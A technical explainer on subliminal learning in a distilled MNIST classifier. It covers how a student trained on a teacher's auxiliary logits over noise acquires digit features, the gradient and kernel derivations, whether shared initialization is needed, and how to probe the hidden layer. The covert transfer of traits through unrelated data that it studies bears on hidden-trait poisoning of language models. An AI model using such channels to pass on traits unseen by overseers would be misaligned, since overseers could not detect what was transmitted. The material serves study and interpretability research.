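# Probing a distilled student's hidden layer for digit features learned by its teacher

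## The digit experiment and what can be asked of the student's hidden layer

Subliminal learning is a neural network's acquisition of a trait or skill from another network's outputs that have no evident connection to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named the phenomenon and demonstrated it mainly in language models. For example, a model fine-tuned on number sequences from a model that loved owls came to prefer owls too. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. The paper also includes a much smaller example that uses a classifier of handwritten digits. A student network trains on images of random noise, each paired with a few numbers from its teacher that don't represent any digit, and afterwards it classifies real handwritten digits well above chance. The network is small enough to record every number inside it, which makes it useful for studying what the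 student's inner layers have learned.

### Networks, logits and distillation

A digit classifier of this kind takes as input the brightnesses of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image. Each unit in the first layer has its own set of weights, one per pixel. It multiplies each brightness by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The second layer does the same to the outputs of the first. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. The network uses the same weights for every image, and the numbers its hidden layers produce for a particular image are that image's activations.

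The network's last layer computes one number per class, called a logit, with no cut-off. A digit classifier has ten logits, and its answer is the digit with the largest. To convert logits to probabilities, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

Training starts from random weights. For each batch of examples, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from a target, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The target in ordinary training is the correct label, while in distillation it is the output of another network, called the teacher. The network that learns to imitate the teacher's outputs is called the student.

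Distillation was already known to teach a student more than its training examples show. Cloud and colleagues compare their digit experiment with an older one by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in which a student distilled on inputs other than the digit 3 learned to recognise 3s. But that student trained on all of the teacher's logits, including the one for 3, so it could copy the teacher's scores for how much each 8 or 5 resembled a 3. Cloud and colleagues train their student without handwritten images or class logits.

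### The recipe

Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network takes 784 inputs and has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each, followed by 13 output logits. Ten are class logits, one per digit, and the other three are auxiliary logits, which have no assigned meaning.

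A head is the linear map that turns the last hidden layer into a group of outputs. This network has two. Writing h(x) for the 256 activations of the last hidden layer on an image x,

h(x) = ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

class logits = C · h(x) + c

auxiliary logits = A · h(x) + a

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two hidden layers, C is the class head (ten rows of 256 weights), A is the auxiliary head (three rows of 256), and the small letters b₁, b₂, c and a are biases. The experiment then runs as follows.

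1. Draw one set of random starting weights and give it to both networks. A copy that never trains is the initial network, which later serves as the baseline.
2. Train the teacher on 50,000 labelled digits for five passes through the data, with a loss on the ten class logits only. Kitkana and Arora kept the remaining 10,000 training images aside for measurements.
3. Make 60,000 noise images by drawing every pixel independently from a uniform distribution, and record the teacher's three auxiliary logits on each.
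4. Train the student on the noise, again for five passes, to match those three logits. With batches of 1,024 this comes to just under 300 updates.
5. Show the student the 10,000 test digits and score the answers of its class head.

The loss in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions and equals zero when they agree. The program applies softmax to each network's three auxiliary logits and compares the resulting distributions. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the softmax output, so only the differences between them affect the loss, and each noise image gives the student only two independent numbers.

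As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) stress in *Learning Through Noise*, the teacher's training does not update its auxiliary head, which keeps its random starting weights. The teacher's auxiliary logits still change because training changes the hidden layers beneath them. The student's class head is not trained either, so at the final test the student computes its digit guesses by applying random, untrained weights to its hidden activations.

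### How well the student does

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the original student, distilled on three auxiliary logits, scored over 50% on the MNIST test set. Kitkana and Arora ran the experiment 100 times with different random seeds and found a mean accuracy of 55.28%, with a standard deviation of 10.48 points and a range of 26.31% to 76.04%.

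The mean over 100 runs is precise, with a standard error of about one point, but single runs vary widely. The difference between two independent runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of nearly 15 points, so a ten-point gap between one student trained with a modification and one trained without it is weak evidence that the modification had an effect. Comparing networks that share a seed solves much of this problem. The seed in these runs fixed the starting weights, the division of the data and the noise images, so two networks with the same seed differ only in what the experimenter changed.

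Other groups have varied the setup. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) doubled the width of the hidden layers and dropped the biases. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a single hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs, which they call ghost outputs. Brockers and colleagues kept the two hidden layers of 256 units but used ten auxiliary outputs and replaced the Kullback–Leibler loss with the mean squared difference between the logits.

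| Source | Hidden layers | Auxiliary outputs | Noise | Loss | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitkana and Arora | 256, 256 | 3 | uniform | Kullback–Leibler | 55.28% (100 seeds) |
| Chauhan and Shah | 512, 512 | 3 | uniform | Kullback–Leibler | 54.3% (5 seeds) |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 20 | Gaussian | squared error | 75.16% |
| Brockers and colleagues | 256, 256 | 10 | uniform | squared error | nears the teacher's as auxiliary outputs increase |

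The effect survives all these changes, but its size differs from one row to the next. It can vary even within one paper. Chauhan and Shah report baselines of 42.3%, 54.3% and 64.3% in different experiments and attribute the differences to separate pools of five seeds. But the spread they report within each pool is at most about six points, so seed differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. Comparisons within one of their experiments are therefore safer than comparisons across them.

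### Why look at the penultimate layer

The last hidden layer is also called the penultimate layer, since only the output comes after it. Both heads take their input from it and from nowhere else. Training through the auxiliary head can therefore affect the digit guesses only by changing these 256 numbers, and because the student's class head stays at its starting values, the effect has an exact form. Let h₀(x) be the initial network's activations on an image and h_S(x) the student's. The biases cancel, and

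change in class logits = C · (h_S(x) − h₀(x)).

The bracket is the activation change. Everything that distillation did to the student's digit guesses is in there, for every image.

Li and colleagues checked the two halves of this argument by freezing parts of their student. When they froze the hidden layer and trained only the auxiliary head, accuracy was 8.37%, the same as for a network with no distillation, because neither the hidden layer nor the class head had changed and so the digit guesses were identical. When they froze both heads and trained only the hidden layer, the student reached 73.11%, against 75.16% in the normal experiment. Changes in the hidden layer therefore account for nearly all of the student's improvement.

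That change must also differ from image to image. Adding the same fixed vector to the activations of every digit would raise or lower each class logit by the same amount on every image, which favours some digits across the board but cannot tell a 4 from a 9. An experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* fits this. When only the biases could train and the weight matrices stayed frozen, the student's accuracy remained near 10%. (Biases in the earlier layer can have somewhat different effects on different images, because of the ReLU cut-off, so the experiment is not a pure test of a fixed shift.)

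The second hidden layer is a better place to look for digit features than the first hidden layer or the class logits. The first hidden layer changes too, but a change there affects the digit guesses only if it carries through the second layer. The class head has ten rows, so the class logits respond to at most ten independent directions in the second layer's 256-dimensional space. Activations can vary along the other 246 or more without changing any class logit, so a student might hold a good deal of digit information there that its accuracy would never reveal.

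In an informal post, the pseudonymous zroe1 compared the principal components of the student's final hidden layer (the directions that account for most of its variation) with those of the untrained network. The number of components clearly above the untrained baseline was roughly the number of auxiliary logits, about three in the standard experiment. The post describes its ideas as speculative and possibly wrong, and the comparison seems to concern the layer's 256-by-256 weight matrix rather than its activations on digits. The result is still useful as a guess about scale, and suggests that whatever the student learned may occupy only a small part of the layer.

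### Four questions about the layer

The statement that the student's hidden layer has learned digits could mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement.

- Can the digits be decoded from the layer? To find out, freeze the student, collect its activations on labelled digits, and fit a new linear classifier that predicts the label from them. Such a classifier is a linear probe, and its accuracy on images kept out of the fitting is the answer.
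- Did distillation add to what can be decoded? Fit a probe to the initial network in the same way and subtract its accuracy from the student's. The difference is the probe gain.
- Are digits encoded as they are in the teacher? Here one can apply the teacher's trained class head to the student's activations with no refitting, or compute an alignment score, which measures how similar the two networks' activations are on the same images.
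- Does the student use that encoding when it classifies? This takes an intervention: remove or replace part of the activations, then see what happens to the accuracy of the student's own class head.

The first two are the easiest to confuse. An untrained network already preserves much of what distinguishes one digit from another, because a random layer of 256 units mixes the pixels but keeps the differences between a 0 and a 1. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a probe gets 92% on the student and 91% on the initial network. The digits can then be decoded from the student's hidden layer, but distillation contributed almost nothing to the probe's accuracy. Reporting only the 92% would wrongly credit the teacher for accuracy that was almost all present with the initial random weights.

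The probe gain could be zero even in a student whose class-head accuracy had risen from 10% to 55%. The hidden layer can only hold information about an image that is already in the pixels, and training can only rearrange that information. For example, training might move digit differences from directions that do not affect the class head's output into the few that do. A freshly fitted probe can use any of these directions, so it might do as well before the move as after. The student's accuracy therefore cannot substitute for a probe result. No known study has fitted a probe to this student's penultimate layer. The MNIST papers report class-head accuracy, weight similarity, and the alignment of gradients or activations, but not decodability or probe gain.

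Conversely, poor accuracy does not prove that the hidden layer holds no digit features. When Brockers and colleagues gave the student a new random class head before distillation, the student's accuracy stayed at chance for every number of auxiliary outputs they tried. But the class head, which uses the hidden layer to classify digits, takes no part in the student's training. With the same seed and noise, this failed student's hidden layer would therefore be identical to a successful student's, as would every probe and alignment score computed from it.

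There is some direct evidence that the student's hidden layer resembles the teacher's. Chauhan and Shah compared the last hidden layers of student and teacher by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that disregards rotation and overall scale. They moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 steps and found that CKA and student accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. Because the distance between the starting weights drives both quantities, this correlation does not establish that the student's class head relies on what the two layers share. A high CKA score alone is not evidence of distillation either, because teacher and student start from the same random network and were partly alike before the student trained. The baseline here, too, has to be the CKA score between the initial network and the teacher.

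The equation for the change in class logits shows that the student's gain can only come through the change in its hidden activations. It does not show which part of that change produces the gain, or whether that part is the one that a probe detects or that the teacher shares. Kitkana and Arora removed one component of the student's updates during training, and accuracy fell to chance. This intervention tests how the layer formed. Testing what the finished student relies on requires editing its activations after training while leaving the weights unchanged.

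## How digit information gets into the student's hidden layer

The same weights process noise and digits, so training on noise also changes the student's activations on digits. How they change depends on what the teacher and student share at the start. In the standard experiment they share every starting weight, and a short calculation shows that the student's first training step then points partly in the direction the teacher moved. In other experiments, the teacher and student have unrelated hidden layers and share only the two heads. The student still picks up digit information, but through a different mechanism, in which the number of auxiliary logits limits how much of the hidden layer the information can reach.

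### The first step from a shared start

Let θ stand for all the weights and biases of the two hidden layers, about 267,000 numbers in the standard network. Training on digits changes the teacher's θ by Δθ_T, a list with one change for each number. The student's θ is still at the starting values.

If the changes are small, the activations respond in proportion to them. The proportions for a noise image n form a table called the Jacobian, J(n), with one row per hidden activation and one column per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which that activation changes when that weight changes. So

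h_T(n) − h₀(n) ≈ J(n) · Δθ_T.

Both networks have the same auxiliary head A at this point, so their auxiliary logits on n differ by A · J(n) · Δθ_T. Take the student's loss to be half the squared difference, added up over a batch of noise images. Gradient descent moves every weight down the slope of this loss, and the student's first step comes out as

Δθ_S = η · Σ (A J(n))ᵀ (A J(n)) · Δθ_T,

where η sets the step size, the sum runs over the noise images and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. From right to left, the formula takes the teacher's weight change, turns it into a change in activations and then in auxiliary logits, and carries that mismatch back to the student's weights.

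A matrix of the form BᵀB is positive semi-definite, which means that it may stretch or turn a vector but never turns it by more than 90 degrees. Sums of such matrices have the same property. The inner product of the two changes (multiply them entry by entry and add) is therefore

Δθ_T · Δθ_S = η · Σ ‖A J(n) Δθ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared changes that digit training made to the teacher's auxiliary logits on noise. It is zero only if digit training changed none of those logits, which practically never happens with random noise. When the sum is positive, the student's first step has a component in the teacher's direction.

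Brockers and colleagues give this derivation as a restatement of a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. The original theorem assumes that the teacher took a single small gradient step. Δθ_T then points down the gradient of the teacher's loss, so a student step with a positive component along Δθ_T also lowers that loss, without any labels. The argument is not specific to digits, so Cloud and colleagues could also offer it as an explanation of the owl experiment.

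The real experiments differ from the derivation in two ways. Kitkana and Arora's Kullback–Leibler loss puts an extra three-by-three matrix between (A J)ᵀ and A J, but that matrix is also positive semi-definite, so the conclusion still holds. The more important difference is that most of the MNIST experiments use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the overall step can lose its positive component along Δθ_T. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that the effect also appears with plain gradient descent, so it doesn't depend on Adam's rescaling.

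### A three-number example

Take a hidden layer of three activations and let there be just three weights, each of which sets one activation directly. J is then the identity matrix for every image, and changes in weights and changes in activations are the same thing. Suppose that the first activation carries digit information and that training raises it by 1 in the teacher, so the teacher's change is (1, 0, 0). The auxiliary head has a single row, (1, 1, 0)/√2. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

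The teacher's auxiliary logit rises by 1/√2, or about 0.71. The student's logit is now 0.71 too low, and this one number is all the student has to go on. Gradient descent spreads the correction over the weights in proportion to the auxiliary row. With a step size of 1 the student's change is

0.71 · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (½, ½, 0).

The student's auxiliary logit has now also risen by 0.71, so the loss is zero and training stops. The student has gained half of the teacher's digit change and an equally large change in the second activation, which the teacher's training did not affect.

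A second auxiliary row, (1, −1, 0)/√2, would contribute (½, −½, 0), and the two contributions would add up to the teacher's full change. A row such as (0, 0, 1) would contribute nothing because the teacher's change has no component along it. Random rows usually overlap partly with the change, so each new one tends to recover a little more of the digit direction and cancel some of the unrelated component.

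The example oversimplifies by using the same Jacobian for every image, which means extra noise images teach the student nothing new. In a real network, a ReLU unit that is off for an image contributes nothing on that image, so a single auxiliary logit sums a different set of hidden units from image to image. Many noise images together can therefore distinguish changes that would look the same on any one image.

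Brockers and colleagues found that noise images can replace auxiliary logits to a considerable extent. With a single auxiliary logit, using more noise images raised the student's accuracy to about 83%, after which it declined. With only 1,000 noise images per pass, adding auxiliary logits stopped improving accuracy at about 29%.

### After the first step

Later steps start from a student whose weights have already changed, so its Jacobian is different, and the teacher's own change came from hundreds of steps. At every training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the distillation loss with the gradient of the digit-classification loss on held-out digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps. The mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.0075. This is small, but two random directions in a space of 270,000 dimensions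 typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, and it is as often negative as positive. Alignment was highest early in training, when the student's digit loss also fell fastest.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, calculate the result of many training steps, assuming that activations keep changing in proportion to changes in the weights. A student that matches every auxiliary logit would end up with the teacher's weight change projected onto the row space of the Jacobian, with the rows for all the noise images stacked together. In other words, it would acquire only the part of the teacher's change that affects at least one auxiliary logit on at least one noise image.

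How much of the teacher's change survives the projection depends on how many numbers the student has to match. Zhang and Chen, whose paper is mostly about quantum networks, trained an ordinary network for comparison, with one hidden layer of 128 units and six auxiliary logits. They used 102,400 noise images, which gives about 614,000 numbers to match with roughly 103,000 weights. By their calculation, nearly all of the task-relevant part of the teacher's change survives. Kitkana and Arora used 60,000 noise images with two independent numbers each, which gives only 120,000 constraints on 267,000 hidden-layer weights. More than half of the directions in weight space therefore stay unconstrained even if the student matches everything. Many of those directions may be irrelevant to digits, so this count alone doesn't predict the student's accuracy.

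The proportional relationship fails when the teacher moves too far. Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate while keeping the student's training fixed, and the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher's weights ended up further from the start. Chauhan (2025), in the informal research post *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, reports a sharper drop, from about 50% to 10%, when the teacher's learning rate went from 0.001 to 0.01, although the teacher still scored 96.3%. Zhang and Chen attribute the fall to the changing Jacobian, since a student far from its teacher can match the auxiliary logits through changes unrelated to digits. That is plausible, but a teacher that moves far also changes its class head, which the student never copies, and neither experiment separates the two causes.

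### From a noise image to a digit's class logits

Getting closer to the teacher's weights does not by itself improve any particular output. Li and colleagues therefore follow the effect of a step on noise through to the class logits for a digit. Their calculation starts from the matrix

K(x, n) = J(x) · J(n)ᵀ,

which describes how an update that shifts the activations on a noise image n also shifts the activations on a digit x. If the two images engage the network's weights in unrelated ways, K is close to zero and training on n does nothing for x. With the heads on either side it becomes

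M = C · K(x, n) · Aᵀ.

Li and colleagues call this the cross-task kernel. It has one row per class logit and one column per auxiliary logit. Each entry is how much correcting one auxiliary logit on the noise image changes one class logit on the digit.

In the simplest case the teacher takes one gradient step on the digit x, and the student then takes one on the noise image n. The student's class logits on x change by approximately

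−η η_T · M Mᵀ · g,

where η_T is the teacher's step size and g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the class logits. The vector −g raises the correct digit's logit and lowers the others. Since M Mᵀ is positive semi-definite, the student's logits never move against it. The student improves on a digit that it has never encountered because its auxiliary head passes on a trace of what the teacher's training did to the shared layers.

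For realistic training, the formula splits into several sums. One comes from the steps in which the teacher trained on x, and it keeps the positive semi-definite form. The others come from the drift of the Jacobian and from the teacher's steps on other images. Li and colleagues treat these as noise that averages out over training.

That can't be quite right for the reported accuracy, which was measured on test images. The teacher never trained on those images, so for a test image the guaranteed sum is empty and the whole improvement has to come from the teacher's steps on other images. Presumably these are steps on training digits that resemble the test digit and have similar Jacobians, as in ordinary generalisation. The kernel still describes well how a signal can get from noise to digits, but it guarantees an improvement only in the one-image case.

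The kernel also suggests a limit on how much a small auxiliary head can pass on. For any one noise image, M Mᵀ has rank at most m, the number of auxiliary logits, so three auxiliary logits can push the ten class logits in at most three independent directions. Different noise images give different matrices, whose sum can cover more directions. Li and colleagues varied m from 1 to 100 in their network of 100 hidden units. The student's accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off somewhere between 5 and 10 auxiliary logits. Even with the largest heads, it reached only about 83%, compared with its teacher's 96%.

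They conclude that the features needed for MNIST occupy only a few dimensions, but the amount of noise could also explain the plateau at 5 to 10 logits. In experiments by Brockers and colleagues, the student's accuracy reached at most 29% with 1,000 noise images per pass, but came close to the teacher's with 60,000 fresh ones. The plateau may therefore be specific to one training set-up rather than a property of handwritten digits.

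### When only the heads match

If the student has new random hidden layers and only its two heads are identical to the teacher's, the calculation for the first step no longer applies, because it requires a common starting point and a common Jacobian. Brockers and colleagues argue that digit information can still reach the student, for a simpler reason.

Each auxiliary logit is the inner product of one row of A with the hidden activations, plus a bias. A student that reproduces all m logits must therefore agree with the teacher on the part of the activation vector that lies in the span of the m rows (the set of vectors that one can build by scaling the rows and adding them). If P is the projection onto that span, successful training means

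P · h_S(n) ≈ P · h_T(n).

In the remaining 256 − m directions the student can do anything at all without affecting its loss.

The rows are random, so their span captures on average a fraction m/d of the squared length of any given vector, where m is the number of auxiliary logits and d is the width of the layer. With 256 units, this is about 1.2% for three auxiliary logits, 3.9% for ten, and 20% for fifty.

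Suppose the teacher has learned to shift images of a 4 by some distance along the class head's row for 4. The student reproduces only the part of this shift that lies in the span, so its class head receives about m/d of the teacher's signal, mixed with whatever the untrained directions contain. The projected class directions also lie closer together, and with fewer than ten auxiliary logits they can't all be independent. Brockers and colleagues therefore expect good accuracy only when m exceeds the number of classes and is a reasonable fraction of d.

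The argument also assumes that the student's match with the teacher on noise carries over to digits, which look nothing like noise. No theorem guarantees this, so it needs to be tested experimentally.

Brockers and colleagues drew new starting weights for the first hidden layer, the second, or both, using 20 random seeds for each condition. The student always did worse than with a shared start, but it rose above chance again once there were enough auxiliary logits. In the most favourable version, teacher and student had unrelated hidden layers but the same two heads, with 500 auxiliary logits. The researchers froze the class head while training the teacher and the auxiliary head while training the student on five million noise images. The student reached 96.82% accuracy on the MNIST test digits, compared with 96.86% for its teacher.

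Five hundred random rows span all 256 dimensions of the hidden layer, so a student that matches the logits must match every hidden activation. The shared class head then gives the same answers as it does in the teacher. Surprisingly, the agreement on noise carried over to digits almost perfectly. By the m/d argument, three auxiliary logits should transmit very little to a student with re-drawn layers, and this result doesn't imply that they would be enough.

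The student's architecture can also differ from the teacher's. With only the heads in common, transfer still occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer. It also occurred when the student was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with about as many weights as the teacher (roughly 338,000). Brockers and colleagues found that students did badly when their first hidden layer was very narrow or very wide. The narrow ones couldn't reproduce the teacher's logits, and the wide ones fitted the training noise but did much worse on new noise.

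A very wide hidden layer can lower the student's accuracy even when the student and teacher start from identical weights. As Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of both networks together, the student's accuracy first improved and then collapsed, while the teacher's stayed high. The main cause was drift in the student's auxiliary head, which is trained along with the hidden layers. When the layer is very wide, the random part of the head's gradient outweighs the useful part and slowly rotates the head away from the teacher's. Freezing the auxiliary head made the decline much slower.

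A mismatch between the student's and teacher's auxiliary heads both weakens and distorts what the student learns. Brockers and colleagues added random noise to the student's copy of the head before distillation. If r is the size of that noise relative to the head's own weights, they calculate that, for small r, the alignment between the student's and the teacher's weight changes falls by a factor of at least √(1 + r²). This factor doesn't depend on the number of auxiliary logits, so adding more of them doesn't restore the alignment. Part of the teacher's signal ends up in the wrong hidden directions, where a newly fitted probe might still detect it but the teacher's class head would not.

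### Is a shared start necessary?

Li and colleagues call shared initialization a strict prerequisite for subliminal learning. Their evidence is that a student scored 75.16% when it started from the same random weights as its teacher, but only 9.52%, no better than guessing, when the two started from different weights. This seems to contradict the results with re-drawn hidden layers, which appeared four months earlier and which Li and colleagues do not cite.

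Li and colleagues write in their appendix only that the teacher trained "from a different initial state", and the contradiction depends on which parts of the network were different. In the paper's notation, the initial state includes the hidden layer and both heads, so the phrase most naturally means that the whole network was initialized differently, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

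| Hidden layers | Auxiliary head | Class head | Student's accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | shared | approaches the teacher's with more auxiliary logits | Brockers and colleagues |
| re-drawn | shared | shared | above chance with enough auxiliary logits | Brockers and colleagues |
| shared | re-drawn | shared | much reduced | Brockers and colleagues |
| shared | shared | re-drawn | chance | Brockers and colleagues |
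| re-drawn | apparently re-drawn | apparently re-drawn | 9.52% | Li and colleagues |

If the heads were new as well, both papers' arguments predict the 9.52% result, since a mismatched class head alone keeps a student at chance on average. The measurements are then compatible, but Li and colleagues' experiment can't show that a shared start is strictly necessary, because it changes three things at once. The kernel argument doesn't establish this either, since it shows that a shared start is sufficient in an idealised case but doesn't rule out other routes. Repeating the experiment with a new hidden layer and the original heads would test the claim directly. With 20 auxiliary logits and 100 hidden units, m/d is 20%, and the subspace argument predicts a student above chance.

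In a related result from Chauhan's post, a student trained on one teacher's auxiliary logits reached 56.2%. Averaging in the logits of a second teacher with a different initialization cut this to 24.6%, and averaging five teachers cut it to 14.7%. Chauhan takes this as proof that transfer depends on shared initialization. But the post does not specify whether the extra teachers also had their own auxiliary heads. If they did, averaging mixes logits computed from the hidden layers in incompatible ways, and the result fits the head-matching account equally well.

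The newest evidence comes from language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models on number sequences from a teacher with a favourite animal, and compared teacher-student pairs with and without shared initial weights. They counted how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, 97% of runs met this criterion when teacher and student were the same model, and the median gain in the animal's probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues used a permutation test to show that even this many would be very unlikely by chance. So transfer between language models does not strictly require shared initial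 weights either, though it is far weaker without them.

The MNIST results are consistent with this. Matching heads can replace shared starting weights when there are many auxiliary logits and plenty of noise. The standard experiment has only three auxiliary logits, and its success depends heavily on sharing those weights.

### Why noise works better than digits

Li and colleagues found that a student learned more about digits by copying the teacher's auxiliary logits on noise than on real digits. They compared five kinds of input, using 20 auxiliary logits. Uniform and Gaussian noise gave the highest accuracy, followed by real MNIST images. Digits with shuffled pixels and a constant grey image both did worse than real digits, and the grey image transferred almost nothing.

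Li and colleagues explain this with the matrix K(x, n). Real images vary in relatively few ways, so their Jacobians cover few directions in weight space, and an update on one leaves most other directions unchanged. Noise varies in every direction, so an update on it affects everything that might matter for a later digit. They compare noise to a broadband probe, a test signal that contains all frequencies.

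The explanation accounts well for the constant image, which gives the student the same few numbers repeatedly, but it is less convincing for real digits. According to the paper, structured inputs fail because their Jacobians are nearly perpendicular to those of the task images. Here, however, the structured inputs are task images, and the Jacobian of one 4 should overlap with that of another 4 more than the Jacobian of random noise does. The digits' Jacobians may overlap strongly, but mostly in directions that all digits share, which do little to distinguish a 4 from a 9. The five inputs also differ in overall brightness and contrast, which changes the size of the gradients, and the experiment does not control for this.

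Brockers and colleagues found that for convolutional students, smooth, cloud-like noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, worked better than noise with independent pixels. Small filters respond to local patterns such as edges and gradients, which independent noise does not activate reliably. The best input therefore seems to depend on the network, and maximum randomness is a good choice only for fully connected layers.

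### Where a probe should find the digits

One prediction from the derivations is that, with m auxiliary logits, most of the change in the student's second-layer weights W₂ should lie in about m directions. When the student corrects its auxiliary logits on a noise image, the gradient for W₂ pushes the 256 activations of the last hidden layer along a combination of the rows of A, except for units that ReLU has switched off. This prediction fits the informal principal-component comparison mentioned earlier, in which roughly as many components stood out from the untrained baseline as there were auxiliary logits. The match should be only approximate because ReLU switches off different units on different images, Adam rescales the updates, and changes in the first hidden layer spread through W₂ to all 256 units.

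Another prediction is that a probe can do better than the student's own class head. For example, the student with re-drawn hidden layers and three auxiliary logits reproduces a component of the teacher's digit shift that has 1.2% of the shift's squared length, or about 11% of its length. A probe can align with that component and detect the full 11%, but the student's class head detects only 1.2% because its rows are fixed and point in other directions.

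What the student reproduces from its teacher may not raise a probe's accuracy above what the random starting weights already allow. Brockers and colleagues trained a classifier on top of frozen random layers and found that its accuracy increased with the width of the last random layer. In a 256-unit layer, a few new directions could duplicate digit information that the other directions already contain.

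Without training a student, one can estimate how much digit information the auxiliary channel can carry by fitting a classifier to the teacher's three auxiliary logits on labelled digits and testing it on new digits. A student with re-drawn hidden layers that matches its teacher perfectly will have the same three numbers available in its hidden layer. A student that shares the teacher's starting weights may have more, because training on noise pulls its weights towards the teacher's in directions that the three auxiliary rows do not span.

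## Fitting a digit probe and choosing what to compare it with

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the linear probe as a general tool for studying neural networks. They compared it to a thermometer because it measures one layer without influencing the network. Fitting a probe to the student's last hidden layer is routine. Choosing which other networks to probe in the same way is harder, because distillation is only one of several possible causes of a high score on the student.

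### The procedure

1. Freeze the student's weights once distillation has ended.
2. Run labelled digits through the student and store the 256 activations of the last hidden layer for each image, along with its label. Divide the images into a fitting set, a validation set and a test set. MNIST has enough images for 50,000, 10,000 and 10,000.
3. Shift and rescale each activation so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the fitting set, and apply the same shift and scale to the other two sets. Units that output zero on every image can stay at zero.
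4. Fit a multinomial logistic regression (a linear map followed by softmax) to the fitting set. Do this for several strengths of regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights.
5. Keep the strength with the lowest prediction loss on the validation set.
6. Measure the accuracy of that one probe on the test set.
7. Do the same for every comparison network, then repeat the whole experiment with new random seeds.

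For an activation vector h, the probe assigns digit k the probability

p(k | h) = the k-th entry of softmax(W h + b),

where W has ten rows of 256 weights and b has ten biases, 2,570 numbers in all. The fitting minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ ‖W‖²

over the N fitting images, where yᵢ is the correct digit for image i. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives the correct digits high probability. In the second term, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength of the penalty.

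Alain and Bengio point out that minimising the cross-entropy of a linear classifier is a convex problem, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With the penalty added, anyone who fits the same activations with the same λ gets essentially the same probe, so a difference between two networks can't come from the probe's starting weights. In their MNIST experiment, Alain and Bengio limited overfitting by early stopping on a validation set of 10,000 images.

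Step 3 rescales the activations because distillation may change their overall size. A probe needs larger weights to use small activations, so without rescaling the same λ would penalise one network's probe more than another's. For the same reason, it's better to choose λ separately for each network by the same rule than to fix one value for all.

The teacher trained on most of the MNIST training images, and a network often separates the classes more cleanly on images it trained on than on new ones. A probe fitted to those images may therefore do slightly worse on the test set than the teacher's hidden layer would allow. The experimenter could instead fit and validate the probes for all the networks on the 10,000 images that Kitkana and Arora held back from the teacher. The seed determines which images these are, so the experimenter has to save the split along with the weights.

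The probe has the same form as the student's class head, but its weights are fitted to labelled digits. If the probe scores clearly below the class head on the same student, there is probably an error in the code or in the choice of λ.

Unlike the student's accuracy, a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on a matching class head. Brockers and colleagues describe an idealised student whose hidden layer maps all images of a digit to a single point, with a different point for each digit. Its random class head assigns digits to the ten points more or less at random, so individual students quite often exceed 20% accuracy by luck. A probe would score close to 100% on every such student, because it is fitted with labels that match each point to its digit.

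### What a random layer already provides

Alain and Bengio also probed a small convolutional network on MNIST before training it. A linear probe's error on test images fell from 8% at the start of the network to 2% after its randomly initialized layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Everything before that ReLU is a linear function of the pixels, so a linear classifier on raw pixels would also have an error of roughly 8%.

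Random layers can make classes harder to separate with a linear classifier than they are in the raw pixels. Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, probed untrained networks on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The probe scored 39.02% on raw pixels but only 36.55% on an untrained VGG11 and 35.50% on an untrained ResNet18, two standard image networks.

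A probe on the standard MNIST student could score above or below the 92% for raw pixels. The student has no convolutions, and its first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 activations, which may lose some detail. The closest measurement comes from Brockers and colleagues, who trained a classifier on top of frozen random layers, which amounts to a linear probe on the initial network. Its accuracy rose with layer width, which they attribute to wider random layers giving a linear classifier a more favourable set of features to combine.

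A wider layer raises the baseline and leaves less room for probe accuracy to improve. If one study uses 256 hidden units and another uses 512, the difference between their students' probe accuracies may have nothing to do with distillation. No published figure can replace a probe on the student's own starting weights, which requires only one more fit.

### The comparison networks

The initial network is the essential comparison, but it can't show why the student's layer has changed. That takes other networks.

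| Network to probe | How to make it | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial network | keep a copy of the starting weights | whether the random layer alone explains the accuracy |
| Teacher | train on labelled digits | how much room there was for improvement |
| Student of a teacher without digit training | distil on noise from random hidden layers | whether any distillation on noise would have the same effect |
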